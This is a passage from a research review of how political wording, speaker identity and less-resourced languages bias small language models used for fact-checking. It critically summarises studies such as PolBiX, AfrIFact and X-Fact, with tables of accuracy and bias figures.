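Models seem to do better when they summarise one article at a time. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of 13,777 American political articles from the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. GPT-5.2 rated the political lean of every article and summary. The summary was less slanted than the article for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% got neutral summaries.

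Summarising therefore reduced slant much more often than it added any, but about seven in ten slanted articles got a summary that was no less slanted. Some of the apparent reductions may be labelling errors. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels a neutral article as slanted and then labels its summary correctly, the browser seems to have removed slant that the article didn't have. In a hand check of 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator 80% of the time.

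This problem affects the totals less. GPT-5.2 rated 60.8% of the articles as centrist, compared with 62.7% of Comet's summaries, 67.9% of Chrome's and 74.8% of Edge's. This suggests that Edge removes a good deal of slant, while Comet removes very little.

Edge also treated the two sides differently, reducing the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. All three browsers neutralised praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41.2% against 22.6% on average). Xia and colleagues read a small sample and found that praise was often in the framing, which a summary easily loses, while criticism was more often in the substance. That may explain much of the difference, but they think Edge may also have a bias.

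Zhang and colleagues had models write neutral summaries of single articles from centre outlets. In most cases, the summaries were about equally similar to left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event.

A model that condenses one article can reduce slant by dropping loaded adjectives and rhetoric, but it can't restore facts that the outlet left out. A model that merges several articles must also choose whose facts get the limited space, and neutral wording doesn't make that choice fair. The first task resembles ClaimCheck's summarisation step, which handles one page at a time, and the second resembles its synthesis step. The browser results are therefore mildly reassuring about summarisation but reveal little about synthesis. The models in these browsers are also probably much larger than Qwen3-4B.

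Condensing can also do harm by removing context and hedges. Xia and colleagues found that summaries more negative than their articles had usually lost both and stated a criticism more directly. For a fact-checker, losing the hedge could matter more than the change in tone, since "officials may have known" and "officials knew" can lead to different verdicts.

### Merging slanted facts

A fact can be true and neutrally worded but still favour one side because the writer chose to include it. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how many such facts remain when a model combines sources. They wrote 1,907 questions about news events and paired each with three short articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning source. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from one article at a time. An automatic process split these answers into single facts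 and marked those that only one side reported and that could sway a reader. Other models then answered the same questions using all three articles.

In a test on 500 questions, Qwen2-7B's answers included 54% of the shared and neutral facts and about 60% of the slanted facts from each side. The merging therefore kept slanted facts at least as often as the others.

The evidence that models amplify a particular side's slant is much weaker. Four small models reproduced more slanted facts from the right than from the centre, but the difference was only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points and wasn't statistically significant for any model. Several newer models were most likely to reproduce slanted facts from the centre. Slanted facts made up about 7% of the single-source answers and 8% to 12% of the combined ones, but this doesn't prove amplification. The 7% figure includes a shared fact once for every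 source that reported it, so an answer that stated every fact once would have a higher share of slanted facts without favouring them.

Larger models did no better. In Qwen 2.5, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the share of slanted facts kept in the summaries by 5.8 to 12.5 points, depending on the political side, but coverage of other facts changed little. This fits the earlier finding that larger models pass on more of a retriever's bias.

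Lai and colleagues also added an instruction to be neutral. For Qwen2-7B, slanted facts fell from 10.0% to 6.7% of the answer, but coverage of the shared and neutral facts fell from 54.0% to 42.8%. Lai and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly saying less instead of filtering out the slant, but the numbers don't quite fit that explanation. The model kept almost the same share of the slanted facts, and if a shorter answer keeps the same slanted facts, they should make up more of it. The reason for the lost coverage is less clear than the loss itself, but the loss suggests caution about any prompt that simply asks for neutrality, including an instruction to judge a claim objectively.

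Deciding which facts are slanted is also partly a matter of opinion. Five human annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.46 after allowing for chance), and the automatic process agreed with their combined labels about as well (0.45).

### Leaving someone out or misreporting them

A merged summary can treat a group unfairly by omitting or misreporting what its members said. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measured both problems in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates. A separate model read each summary and reconstructed what it reported about each speaker, and the researchers compared this reconstruction with the original speech. The summary had left a speaker out if much of the speech was missing from the reconstruction, and had misreported the speaker if the reconstruction contained material that the speech didn't support.

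Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4, the two small models in the test, ignored many of the speakers in the middle of a debate. Telling them to give every speaker equal attention didn't fix this. Huang and colleagues found that the order of their news articles had no significant effect, perhaps because they gave the models only three to nine short articles at a time, while the debates averaged about 25 speeches.

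Cunningham and colleagues then divided the task into steps. In one version, the model summarised each speech separately and merged the results. In another, it also wrote four summaries across the speeches, one each for issues, positions, arguments and proposals, before the final merge. The researchers report that dividing the task reduced the effect of speaking order in every model, but the results for the small models are more complicated in their published regression. The table shows the scores the regression implies for the first, middle and last speakers, where a higher score means a more faithful account.

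| Model and method | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, one step | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B, speech by speech | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B, also by theme | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, speech by speech | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, also by theme | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Summarising each speech first mostly helped the last speakers and made treatment of the speakers more unequal. Only the version with the extra step treated speakers about equally, and its scores were still low for everyone. This matters for modular designs such as ClaimCheck, which is closest to the speech-by-speech version. ClaimCheck usually has far fewer pages than a debate has speeches, but the risk of unequal treatment should grow as it searches again and adds more pages.

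Dividing the task didn't remove the differences between parties or languages. The Claude models' summaries covered left-of-centre parties more fully, as did Phi-4's once the task was divided. With the one-step method, the small models had missed too many speakers for a party difference to show. The difference was mainly that the summaries left out less of what left-of-centre speakers had said.

The comparison of misreporting is less certain, because Cunningham and colleagues gave a perfect accuracy score to speakers missing from a summary. A party whose members are often left out will therefore seem accurately reported. Calculating accuracy only for speakers who appear in the summary would avoid this.

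Xia and colleagues checked 880 summary sentences by hand and found that 19 contradicted the article. Eleven of those 19 attributed a statement to the wrong person, often by combining statements by two people and crediting both people with all of them. Only nine of the 880 sentences contained a claim that the model had made up.

A tester can find misreporting by checking each sentence of a summary against its source. To find omissions, the tester has to read the source and look for what the summary left out, which takes longer and requires judging what was important enough to include. The tester can do both checks from ClaimCheck's saved report if the source pages are still online.

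## German claims reworded with politically loaded terms

The wording of a claim can bias a model's verdict even when the evidence and summaries are fair. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing one word in each of 930 German claims and asking six models whether each version was true. The models had no evidence to read, so any effect of the wording arose in the verdict step.

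### Neutral words and loaded words

The "X" in the title stands for "X-phemisms", meaning both euphemisms, which make something sound better, and dysphemisms, which make it sound worse. In one pair, *Sozialabgaben* (social contributions) becomes *Zwangsabgaben* (mandatory contributions), which presents the same payments as coercion. In another, a recession becomes a "pause in growth".

Jakob and colleagues collected 126 such terms from theses, articles and Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o mini generate 450 more pairs. They searched collections of German news articles, tweets and fact-checked claims and found 3,677 candidate sentences containing one of the words. They then swapped the word and had a language model correct the grammar.

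Two annotators removed the pairs in which the swap changed the facts. The first read all the candidates and kept 31.4%. The second reviewed the remaining pairs and kept 80.5%, leaving 930 pairs. One rejected pair replaced "social assistance" with "Hartz IV", the name of a particular benefit.

Some of the remaining pairs may still differ in meaning as well as tone. The rules treated "government" and "puppet government" as equivalent, although the second implies that somebody else controls the government. The list of word pairs also includes "climate change" and "weather anomalies". A model may therefore be right to reject only the loaded version of such a claim.

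### Separating politics from judgement

Five annotators labelled the word pairs. They decided whether people who use the second word are further left or right than people who use the first. For social topics, they decided whether those people are more libertarian or more authoritarian instead. They also marked a word as judgmental if it expressed an obvious opinion by itself. *Klimahysterie* (climate hysteria) counts as judgmental, but *Sparpolitik* (austerity) doesn't, even though people usually mean it as criticism.

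These two properties overlap. In the published list, about twice as many judgmental replacements shift a claim to the right as to the left. A simple comparison could therefore make a model look biased against the right when it was only reacting to harsh language. To separate the two, Jakob and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of an outcome while holding the other factors fixed:

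*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

*x* = *β* + *α*₁*t*<sub>g</sub> + *α*₂*t*<sub>b</sub> + *α*₃*j*<sub>b</sub> + *α*₄*j*<sub>e</sub> + *α*₅*s*

*P*(true) is the probability that the model calls the reworded claim true. The two *t* terms are the original claim's correct label and the model's average rating of that claim. *j*<sub>b</sub> is 1 if the original word is judgmental and 0 otherwise, and *j*<sub>e</sub> is defined the same way for its replacement. The political shift *s* is −1 for left or libertarian, 1 for right or authoritarian, and 0 for neither. When the analysis combines economic and social topics, it adds a term for the type of topic.

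So *α*₄ compares judgmental replacements with others of the same political direction, and *α*₅ compares political directions among equally judgmental replacements. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 0.5, for example, halves the odds of "true", which lowers a 50% chance to 33%. Moving from a left-worded to a right-worded replacement takes two steps of *s*, so the odds ratio is e<sup>2*α*₅</sup>.

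### Judgmental words lowered the ratings most

The table gives odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients for all topics. A ratio below 1 means the model was less likely to call the claim true. For the "objective" columns, the prompt included the extra sentence "Evaluate objectively and independently of opinions or political interpretation."

| Model | Judgmental word, plain prompt | Judgmental word, objective prompt | Right instead of left, plain prompt | Right instead of left, objective prompt |
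|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| o4-mini | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | – | 0.57 | – |

Judgmental words significantly lowered every model's ratings under both prompts. With the plain prompt, a judgmental replacement would lower a 50% chance of "true" to 26% for Llama 3.3 and to 11% for o4-mini. The political slant of the wording had a significant effect only for Llama 3.3 and Maverick with the plain prompt, and both rated left-worded claims higher. For Maverick, this effect was nearly as large as that of judgmental wording.

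The combined figures obscure opposite leans in o4-mini, which favoured left-worded claims on social topics with the plain prompt and right-worded claims on economic topics with the objective prompt. But Jakob and colleagues tested the political effect 33 times across models, prompts and topic groups. Six results were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. Only Maverick's combined result remains significant if the threshold is tightened to account for all 33 tests.

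Asking the models to be objective didn't remove either effect. Judgmental words then had a weaker effect in three models and a stronger effect in two. On economic topics, Llama 3.3's coefficient for a shift to the right went from −0.23 to 0.29, so the instruction seems to have reversed the model's lean. The effects of prompts for fair summaries also varied by model.

Maverick is missing from the objective columns because it failed to give a valid answer 92% of the time under the objective prompt, compared with 15% under the plain one. Jakob and colleagues interpret this optimistically, as a refusal to judge without enough context. That would be sensible behaviour in a fact-checker with no evidence, but it leaves Maverick's bias under the objective prompt unmeasured. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 21.2% of plain prompts and 24.5% of objective ones, perhaps partly because a 500-token limit cut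 off its reasoning. If either model failed more often on one side's wording, its remaining answers could misrepresent its bias.

If one party's politicians use harsher language, a checker that tends to reject claims with judgmental words will reject more of that party's true claims, even if it has no political preference.

Loaded words affect a model's opinions differently from its judgments of claims. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions in English that used terms such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The models' opinions moved towards the side that uses the term. Changing the term reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. In the German test, by contrast, judgmental wording made claims less believable whichever side it came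 from.

### How reliable the labels are

The annotators often disagreed. After allowing for chance, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.336 for the type of topic and 0.224 for political direction. They agreed more on whether the replacement word was judgmental (0.495). Random labelling errors pull a regression coefficient towards zero, so the regression probably understates the political effect more than the effect of judgmental words.

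The difference is probably too small to explain the main result. Majority voting among five people makes the labels more reliable, with reliability estimated by a standard formula at roughly 0.59 for political direction and 0.83 for judgmental replacements. After a crude correction that divides each effect by the reliability of its labels, the judgmental effect remains larger than the political-direction effect in every model except Maverick.

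A slant shared by the annotators would be harder to correct. All five scored as libertarian on the political compass test, and most scored as economically left. If they more readily saw right-wing words as judgmental, the regression would attribute part of a political effect to judgmental wording. The word list could cause a similar problem, because Jakob and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o mini may have taken more of the list's disparaging terms from right-wing language.

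The printed annotation guidelines may also have caused confusion. One example labels changing "asylum seeker" to "economic refugee" as a libertarian shift, although the paper elsewhere associates "economic refugee" with the right.

### What evidence would change

A model given evidence would have more than a claim's wording to judge it by. For example, an official table can settle a claim about the rate of social contributions, whatever the speaker calls them. A fact-checker can also answer Not Enough Evidence, while the German test told models to answer True or False even when it was hard to decide.

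In a complete fact-checker, however, the loaded word may also enter the search query. Tang and colleagues found that retrievers return slightly different articles for left-worded and right-worded queries, so the word could affect the verdict step less but the evidence more. Giving both versions of the claim the same evidence would again isolate the effect on the verdict step.

Another possible remedy is to replace loaded words before the model judges the claim. The German data hint that this might help. Replacing a word that was already judgmental raised the estimated chance of a "true" verdict in 10 of 11 combinations of model and prompt. But only two of the increases were significant, and the published list has only ten pairs that start with a judgmental word.

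### Small models and false assumptions

The four open models in the German test each have at least 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of the other two. Small models may behave differently. Exler and colleagues found that small models lean less to the left on questionnaires, so political bias might affect their verdicts less, but that doesn't suggest they would react less to judgmental words.

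Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, tested two small models on another feature of political wording, the presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted. They wrote 1,104 German questions that falsely presupposed a politician had taken part in another party's conference, and put each one to the models three times. One question was whether the far-right AfD resented that its politician Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama 3 8B replied that the AfD had taken it badly, and invented criticism from AfD members.

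| Model | Rejected the assumption | Accepted it | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

Some of the scenarios were deliberately absurd, such as a magic show, but Llama rejected only 19.7% of the unlikely ones. This weakness matters for fact-checkers that have a model write questions about a claim, because a false assumption can end up in the evidence, as it did in Bakke and Heggelund's Matt Gaetz example.

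The results don't show whether a model favours a party, because Sieker and colleagues combined both directions of each pairing, such as an AfD politician at the Left Party's conference and the reverse. GPT-4o rejected 91.4% of the assumptions about those two parties but 69.7% of those about the Left and the centre-left SPD. The gap may arise because a visit between politically similar parties is more plausible. Llama's rejection rate varied less, from 11.9% to 19.3%.

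*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) reports that GPT rejected false claims about the AfD more strongly than false claims about other parties, even on subjects where it had little knowledge. This pattern looks more partisan, but rejecting a false claim is correct, so the test would also need true claims about each party to show whether the model was biased against the AfD.

### Judging arguments with partisan conclusions

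Once a model has evidence, it must judge whether that evidence supports the claim. Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, tested a simplified version of this skill by asking models whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. One argument says that every Republican is a superior politician to every Democrat, that Nikki Haley is a Republican and Kamala Harris a Democrat, and that Haley is therefore the superior politician. This argument is logically valid even though its first premise is absurd. Changing "superior" to "taller" in that premise makes the argument invalid, and swapping the parties and names produces a left-leaning version with the same logic.

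Their bias score starts with each side's wrongly accepted arguments and subtracts its wrongly rejected ones. It then takes the difference between the right and the left, and divides by the number of arguments per side:

Bias = [(*FP*<sub>R</sub> − *FN*<sub>R</sub>) − (*FP*<sub>L</sub> − *FN*<sub>L</sub>)] / *N*

Since both sides have the same number of valid arguments, this score equals the share of right-leaning arguments the model accepts minus the share of left-leaning arguments it accepts. The table shows the English scores for three small uncompressed models, by the number of solved examples in the prompt. It also shows accuracy with 32 examples, averaged over English and German. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

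| Model | Bias, no examples | Bias, 8 examples | Bias, 32 examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −9% | −6% | −7% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | −10% | −12% | −9% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −5% | 3% | 3% | 77% |

Llama and Mistral significantly favoured the left, while Gemma had no significant bias overall. In German, with Swiss parties and politicians, there was no clear lean across the models. The English test named only four politicians, with Donald Trump and Joe Biden replacing Haley and Harris in half the arguments, so a preference for particular people could look like a preference for a party.

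The models had non-political preferences too. When Gubelmann and Karray replaced politicians with chess and poker players, the models at first favoured chess players by an average of 7 percentage points, but this preference almost disappeared with 32 examples. The political bias persisted, but irrelevant text had a much larger effect. Without examples, adding the sentence "the sun rises every day" reduced the models' average accuracy on valid arguments to about 20%. A fact-checker's evidence often includes irrelevant sentences, so this weakness could cause more wrong verdicts than political bias.

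### Changing who made the claim

Researchers can also keep the claim fixed and change who made it. *Unequal Verdicts* does this for gender with five small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and GPT-4.1 Mini. It uses 8,243 PolitiFact statements with three versions of each speaker's job title, such as "judge", "male judge" and "female judge". The models answer True or False without evidence.

Changing the title from male to female changed between 6.5% and 23.6% of a model's verdicts. These figures are hard to interpret because the models' settings allowed some randomness, and the study doesn't report how often a verdict changed when the title stayed the same. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest rate, but its rate was almost identical for every pair of titles, as one would expect if most of the changes were random.

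Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B labelled claims false more often when the speaker was male, by 2.2 or 2.3 percentage points. Phi-4 and Qwen 3 14B did so more often when the speaker was female, by less than one percentage point. The speaker's gender therefore seems to have a real but small effect, and its direction depends on the model.

No published test seems to swap a speaker's party, religion or ethnicity and record a small model's verdict on the same claim. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) runs a similar test for party, but it uses larger and commercial models and adds the speaker's real party instead of swapping it. When the prompt named the party, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 58.9% on Republicans' statements and from 62.5% to 60.9% on Democrats'. Llama 2 70B appears to show a much larger gap, but it answered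 only 3.8% of the prompts that named the party.

Other studies change the speaker but measure support or agreement rather than judgments of truth. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) attributes the same posts to different Spanish party leaders and reports that models playing voters supported a post less when it was attributed to a rival leader. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models agreed less with identical statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China".

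*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) questions whether the second result shows prejudice against Chinese people. In one example, a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. The model's explanation was that such a person would be expected to support the Chinese government's position, so the mismatch between speaker and statement may have caused the drop. A test that swaps Democrats and Republicans would have the same problem unless it used claims that politicians from either party could plausibly make.

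## Claims in African and other less-resourced languages

Models may have very little ability to interpret claims in some languages. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

About half of the claims concern health. Annotators wrote 848 claims in English from 93 World Health Organization articles, and translators put the claims and articles into all ten African languages. Since the content is the same in every language, any difference in scores must come from the language or the translation. The other claims cover culture and news, and native speakers wrote them from Wikipedia and news articles in their own language. These claims are closer to what people read, but they differ from one language to the next.

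The dataset's three tasks are finding the right article, picking out the sentences that settle the claim, and judging the claim. Azime and colleagues tested each task separately, so a mistake in one didn't affect the next.

### Finding the article and the sentence

The first two tasks use a score called nDCG. Each relevant result at rank *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

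When each health claim was matched only against articles in its own language, the best retriever scored 0.63 for English and averaged 0.42 for the African languages. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.58 and 0.32. The version with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.56 and 0.26, so using a model thirteen times larger narrowed the gap between English and the African languages only from 0.30 to 0.26.

Search worked much worse across languages than within a single language. In a mixed-language collection, all 11 versions of the right article counted as correct, so a retriever that ranked the version in the claim's own language first and found none of the others would score 0.22. The retriever that had done best within single languages scored 0.23 for English claims and 0.11 for claims in African languages. Poor search across languages matters because the only page with enough evidence to judge a claim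 in Twi may be in English.

The gap was also large when retrievers had to find the right sentences within a health article. BM25 scored 0.78 in English and averaged 0.38 in the African languages. BM25 only compares words and has no pretraining, so a lack of training data can't explain its gap. The gap probably arose because annotators reused words from the English articles in their claims, and translating the claims and articles separately broke some of these matches. For culture and news, where claims and articles were written in the same language, BM25 averaged 0.54 in the African languages, better than any dense retriever. In Shona it scored 0.80, above its 0.75 in English.

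### Judging claims with the article supplied

In the third task, the models received a claim with the whole article and chose between Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Information. The three labels are about equally common, so random guessing would be about 33% accurate. The table shows accuracy on the health claims, with and without three worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | African languages, no examples | African languages, three examples | English, no examples | English, three examples |
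|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 34.2% | 35.6% | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.4% | 44.3% | 41.3% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.8% | 46.1% | 58.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 26.2% | 37.9% | 28.6% | 61.0% |
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 33.4% | 68.5% | 33.4% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.7% | 56.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 80.5% | 88.3% | 86.8% |

Without examples, most of the small and mid-sized models were close to chance in the African languages. The language wasn't always the cause, since both 14-billion-parameter models were also at or below chance in English. AfriqueQwen, which had further pretraining on African languages, seems to have given nearly every claim the same label. The scoring method may have contributed. For the open models, Azime and colleagues compared the probabilities of the three labels instead of having the model write an answer. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues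 (2026) point out in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test of regional knowledge, that such comparisons can depend on how long the answers are.

Three worked examples doubled AfriqueQwen's accuracy in the African languages, which suggests that it could already process the articles but couldn't follow the task without examples. The examples made most of the small models more useful, but they also widened the accuracy gap between English and the African languages for every model in the table. For Gemma 3 4B, the gap grew from 11 points to 24. A model that gives every claim the same label has no bias by this measure, because it is equally inaccurate in all languages, but it is also useless.

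The next table gives the health results by language, with three examples. The web text column shows how much text each language has in MADLAD, a large multilingual web collection.

| Language | Web text (MB) | Gemma 3 12B | AfriqueQwen-14B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2,400 | 59.8% | 75.6% | 82.2% |
| Hausa | 630 | 53.3% | 72.5% | 80.4% |
| Amharic | 509 | 55.0% | 73.7% | 83.4% |
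| Shona | 266 | 52.9% | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| Zulu | 257 | 49.0% | 71.9% | 79.1% |
| Igbo | 251 | 43.3% | 71.3% | 81.4% |
| Yoruba | 239 | 33.2% | 70.9% | 79.4% |
| Oromo | 88 | 44.0% | 72.9% | 81.0% |
| Twi | 25 | 35.5% | 54.6% | 78.9% |
| Wolof | 5 | 35.1% | 49.4% | 78.1% |

Gemma is generally more accurate in languages with more web text, although its accuracy in Yoruba is lower than the amount of Yoruba text would suggest. AfriqueQwen is nearly equally accurate in eight languages but much less accurate in Twi and Wolof, which have the least text.

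### Does evidence help?

Azime and colleagues also ran the test with the relevant sentences printed separately. They found no consistent benefit and suggested that models often rely on their internal knowledge instead of the evidence. But the "without evidence" prompt already contained the full article, so the comparison measures only whether pointing out the relevant sentences helps, not whether models rely on internal knowledge.

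With three examples in the prompt, pointing out the evidence raised average accuracy in the African languages in 15 of 21 comparisons across the two halves of the dataset. AfriqueQwen gained 9 points on health and 11 on culture and news. Some of the failures may come from faulty data. Pointing out the evidence cut Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on Amharic health claims from 68% to 40%, but raised it from 61% to 82% on Amharic culture and news. A model that can use Amharic evidence for culture and news claims should also be able to use it for health claims, so some of the sentences marked as evidence in the Amharic health articles may be the wrong ones.

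The researchers then fine-tuned AfriqueQwen on 2,328 claims. The most successful method compressed the model and trained only a small set of added weights. The table compares average results across the African languages for this method and for prompting with three worked examples.

| Method | Health, article only | Health, evidence pointed out | Culture and news, article only | Culture and news, evidence pointed out |
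|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 47.2% | 60.0% | 49.2% | 49.7% |
| Three examples | 68.5% | 77.3% | 60.4% | 71.2% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to use marked evidence on health claims, but hardly at all on culture and news. Three examples worked better in every column and needed no training. Azime and colleagues didn't optimise the training settings, so fine-tuning could probably do better than this. (Training all the model's weights left it at chance on health.)

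### Separating the causes

A checker can fail on a claim in a less-resourced language for four reasons: the model reads the language badly, it lacks the relevant knowledge, it can't find a relevant page that exists, or no such page exists. Each problem counts as bias by error rates if it makes the checker less accurate for one group's claims. The four need different remedies, so it's useful to tell them apart.

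Asking a model the same question in two languages separates its language skill from its knowledge. Romanou and colleagues did this with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams, each paired with an English translation. Some questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere, while others concern local facts, such as folk practices, that are recorded mainly in local-language sources. With four options, guessing would score 25%.

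| Model | Universal, original language | Universal, English | Local, original language | Local, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 58.8% | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 62.5% | 71.2% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |

The small models scored 9 to 16 points higher on universal questions when the questions were in English, so weak language skill was clearly a problem. On local questions they gained only 2 to 6 points and still did badly, which suggests that they also lacked the knowledge. GPT-5.5 did worse on local questions in English. The translation may have lost local terms, or the model may recall such facts more easily in the language it learned them in.

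A fact-checking model that can look up evidence still has to understand it. *ORBIT* (Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues, 2026) isolated this step by giving a four-billion-parameter Qwen model the same claims, evidence and images in 81 combinations of claim and evidence language. With everything in English, the model got 55.0% right, compared with about 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 38.7% with evidence in Māori and 37.0% with evidence in Tigrinya. Trieu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the evidence language. But accuracy was also low with English evidence when the claim was in Māori (42.8%) or Tigrinya (40.1%), so the claim's language matters almost as much. Google had translated all the text, and translation errors may account for part of the drop.

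AfrIFact tests retrieval on its own by searching a collection known to contain the right article, so it can't show how often no such article exists. To measure that, native speakers would have to search for evidence on the claims where the checker found none. Any page they found would be one the checker's search had missed, and a better retriever could help only with those claims.

These tests mostly report overall accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a true claim labelled Refuted from one labelled Not Enough Information. The difference matters in ClaimCheck, whose rules can label a claim Refuted because support is missing.

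### A much smaller model on X-Fact

Small size isn't always a disadvantage. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa with 270 million parameters. The comparison used X-Fact, a collection of 31,189 fact-checked claims in 25 languages introduced in *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021). X-Fact has seven verdicts, including "mostly true" and "complicated".

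After fine-tuning, XLM-R reached a macro-F1 of 57.7%, while the best of the larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached 16.9%. On 12 languages that weren't in the fine-tuning data, XLM-R scored 43.2%, and no larger model scored above 15.4%.

The larger models over-predicted the common verdicts. One fine-tuned version of Qwen got 39.5% of claims right but scored only 15.9% on macro-F1, which weights rare and common verdicts equally. Since 39.4% of the training claims are labelled "false", a model that always answered "false" would get about as many right if the test set has a similar mix. As on AVeriTeC, favouring the most common verdict makes a model more likely to misjudge true claims, and this would cause the most errors in languages where true claims are common.

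The size of XLM-R's lead is uncertain. The larger models barely beat random guessing, which would score roughly 12% on macro-F1 with seven labels, and Shcharbakova and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out problems in reading the models' answers. They also updated all of XLM-R's weights during training but only a small added set in the larger models. However, XLM-R scored 51.4% even when they trained only its final classification layer.

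They also report that the larger models had trouble using evidence, but in their table, adding evidence raised macro-F1 in 13 of 18 comparisons. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) likewise reports that an approach that retrieves evidence gave its best results in both languages.

### Translating before checking

If a model reads English best, the simplest remedy is to translate claims into English first. Shah (2026) tried this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, using 190 claims in each language and evidence from fact-checkers' articles.

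| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation raised Llama's score a great deal and Qwen's only a little. But the score counts only Refuted as a correct answer, and none of the claims are labelled Supported. A model would therefore score higher if translation just made it more likely to refute every claim. The test can't show whether translation keeps models from refuting true claims.

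Other evidence supports translation for small models. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) studies the related task of matching social media posts to existing fact-checks. It reports that translation helped most with less-resourced languages, non-Latin scripts and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. However, *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?* (2024) found that translation-based systems failed on Chinese claims because of linguistic and cultural nuances. The results for GPT-5.5 on local questions also suggest that translation may hurt performance once a model handles the original language well.

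Translating the instructions is less promising. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) compared English instructions with instructions in the language of the post, using 20 languages. Switching away from English lowered Qwen 3 14B's macro-F1 by 9.2 points when the prompt was a bare question, but made almost no difference when it included a task description and ten examples. However, adding the examples to the description lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 71.1 to 51.1 with English instructions.

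Trieu and colleagues propose changing the model's internal activity instead of the text. They measure the difference between a passage's representations in English and in another language, average it over several hundred examples, and use that average to correct the model's activity as it reads. They report better results than with translation, but the method needs parallel examples for each language.

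### Confidence and accuracy by region

A weak model does less harm if it withholds a verdict when it is unsure. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this by giving nine of them 5,000 claims in 47 languages, without any evidence. They measured how often each model gave a definite answer, which they call certainty, and how often those answers were right.

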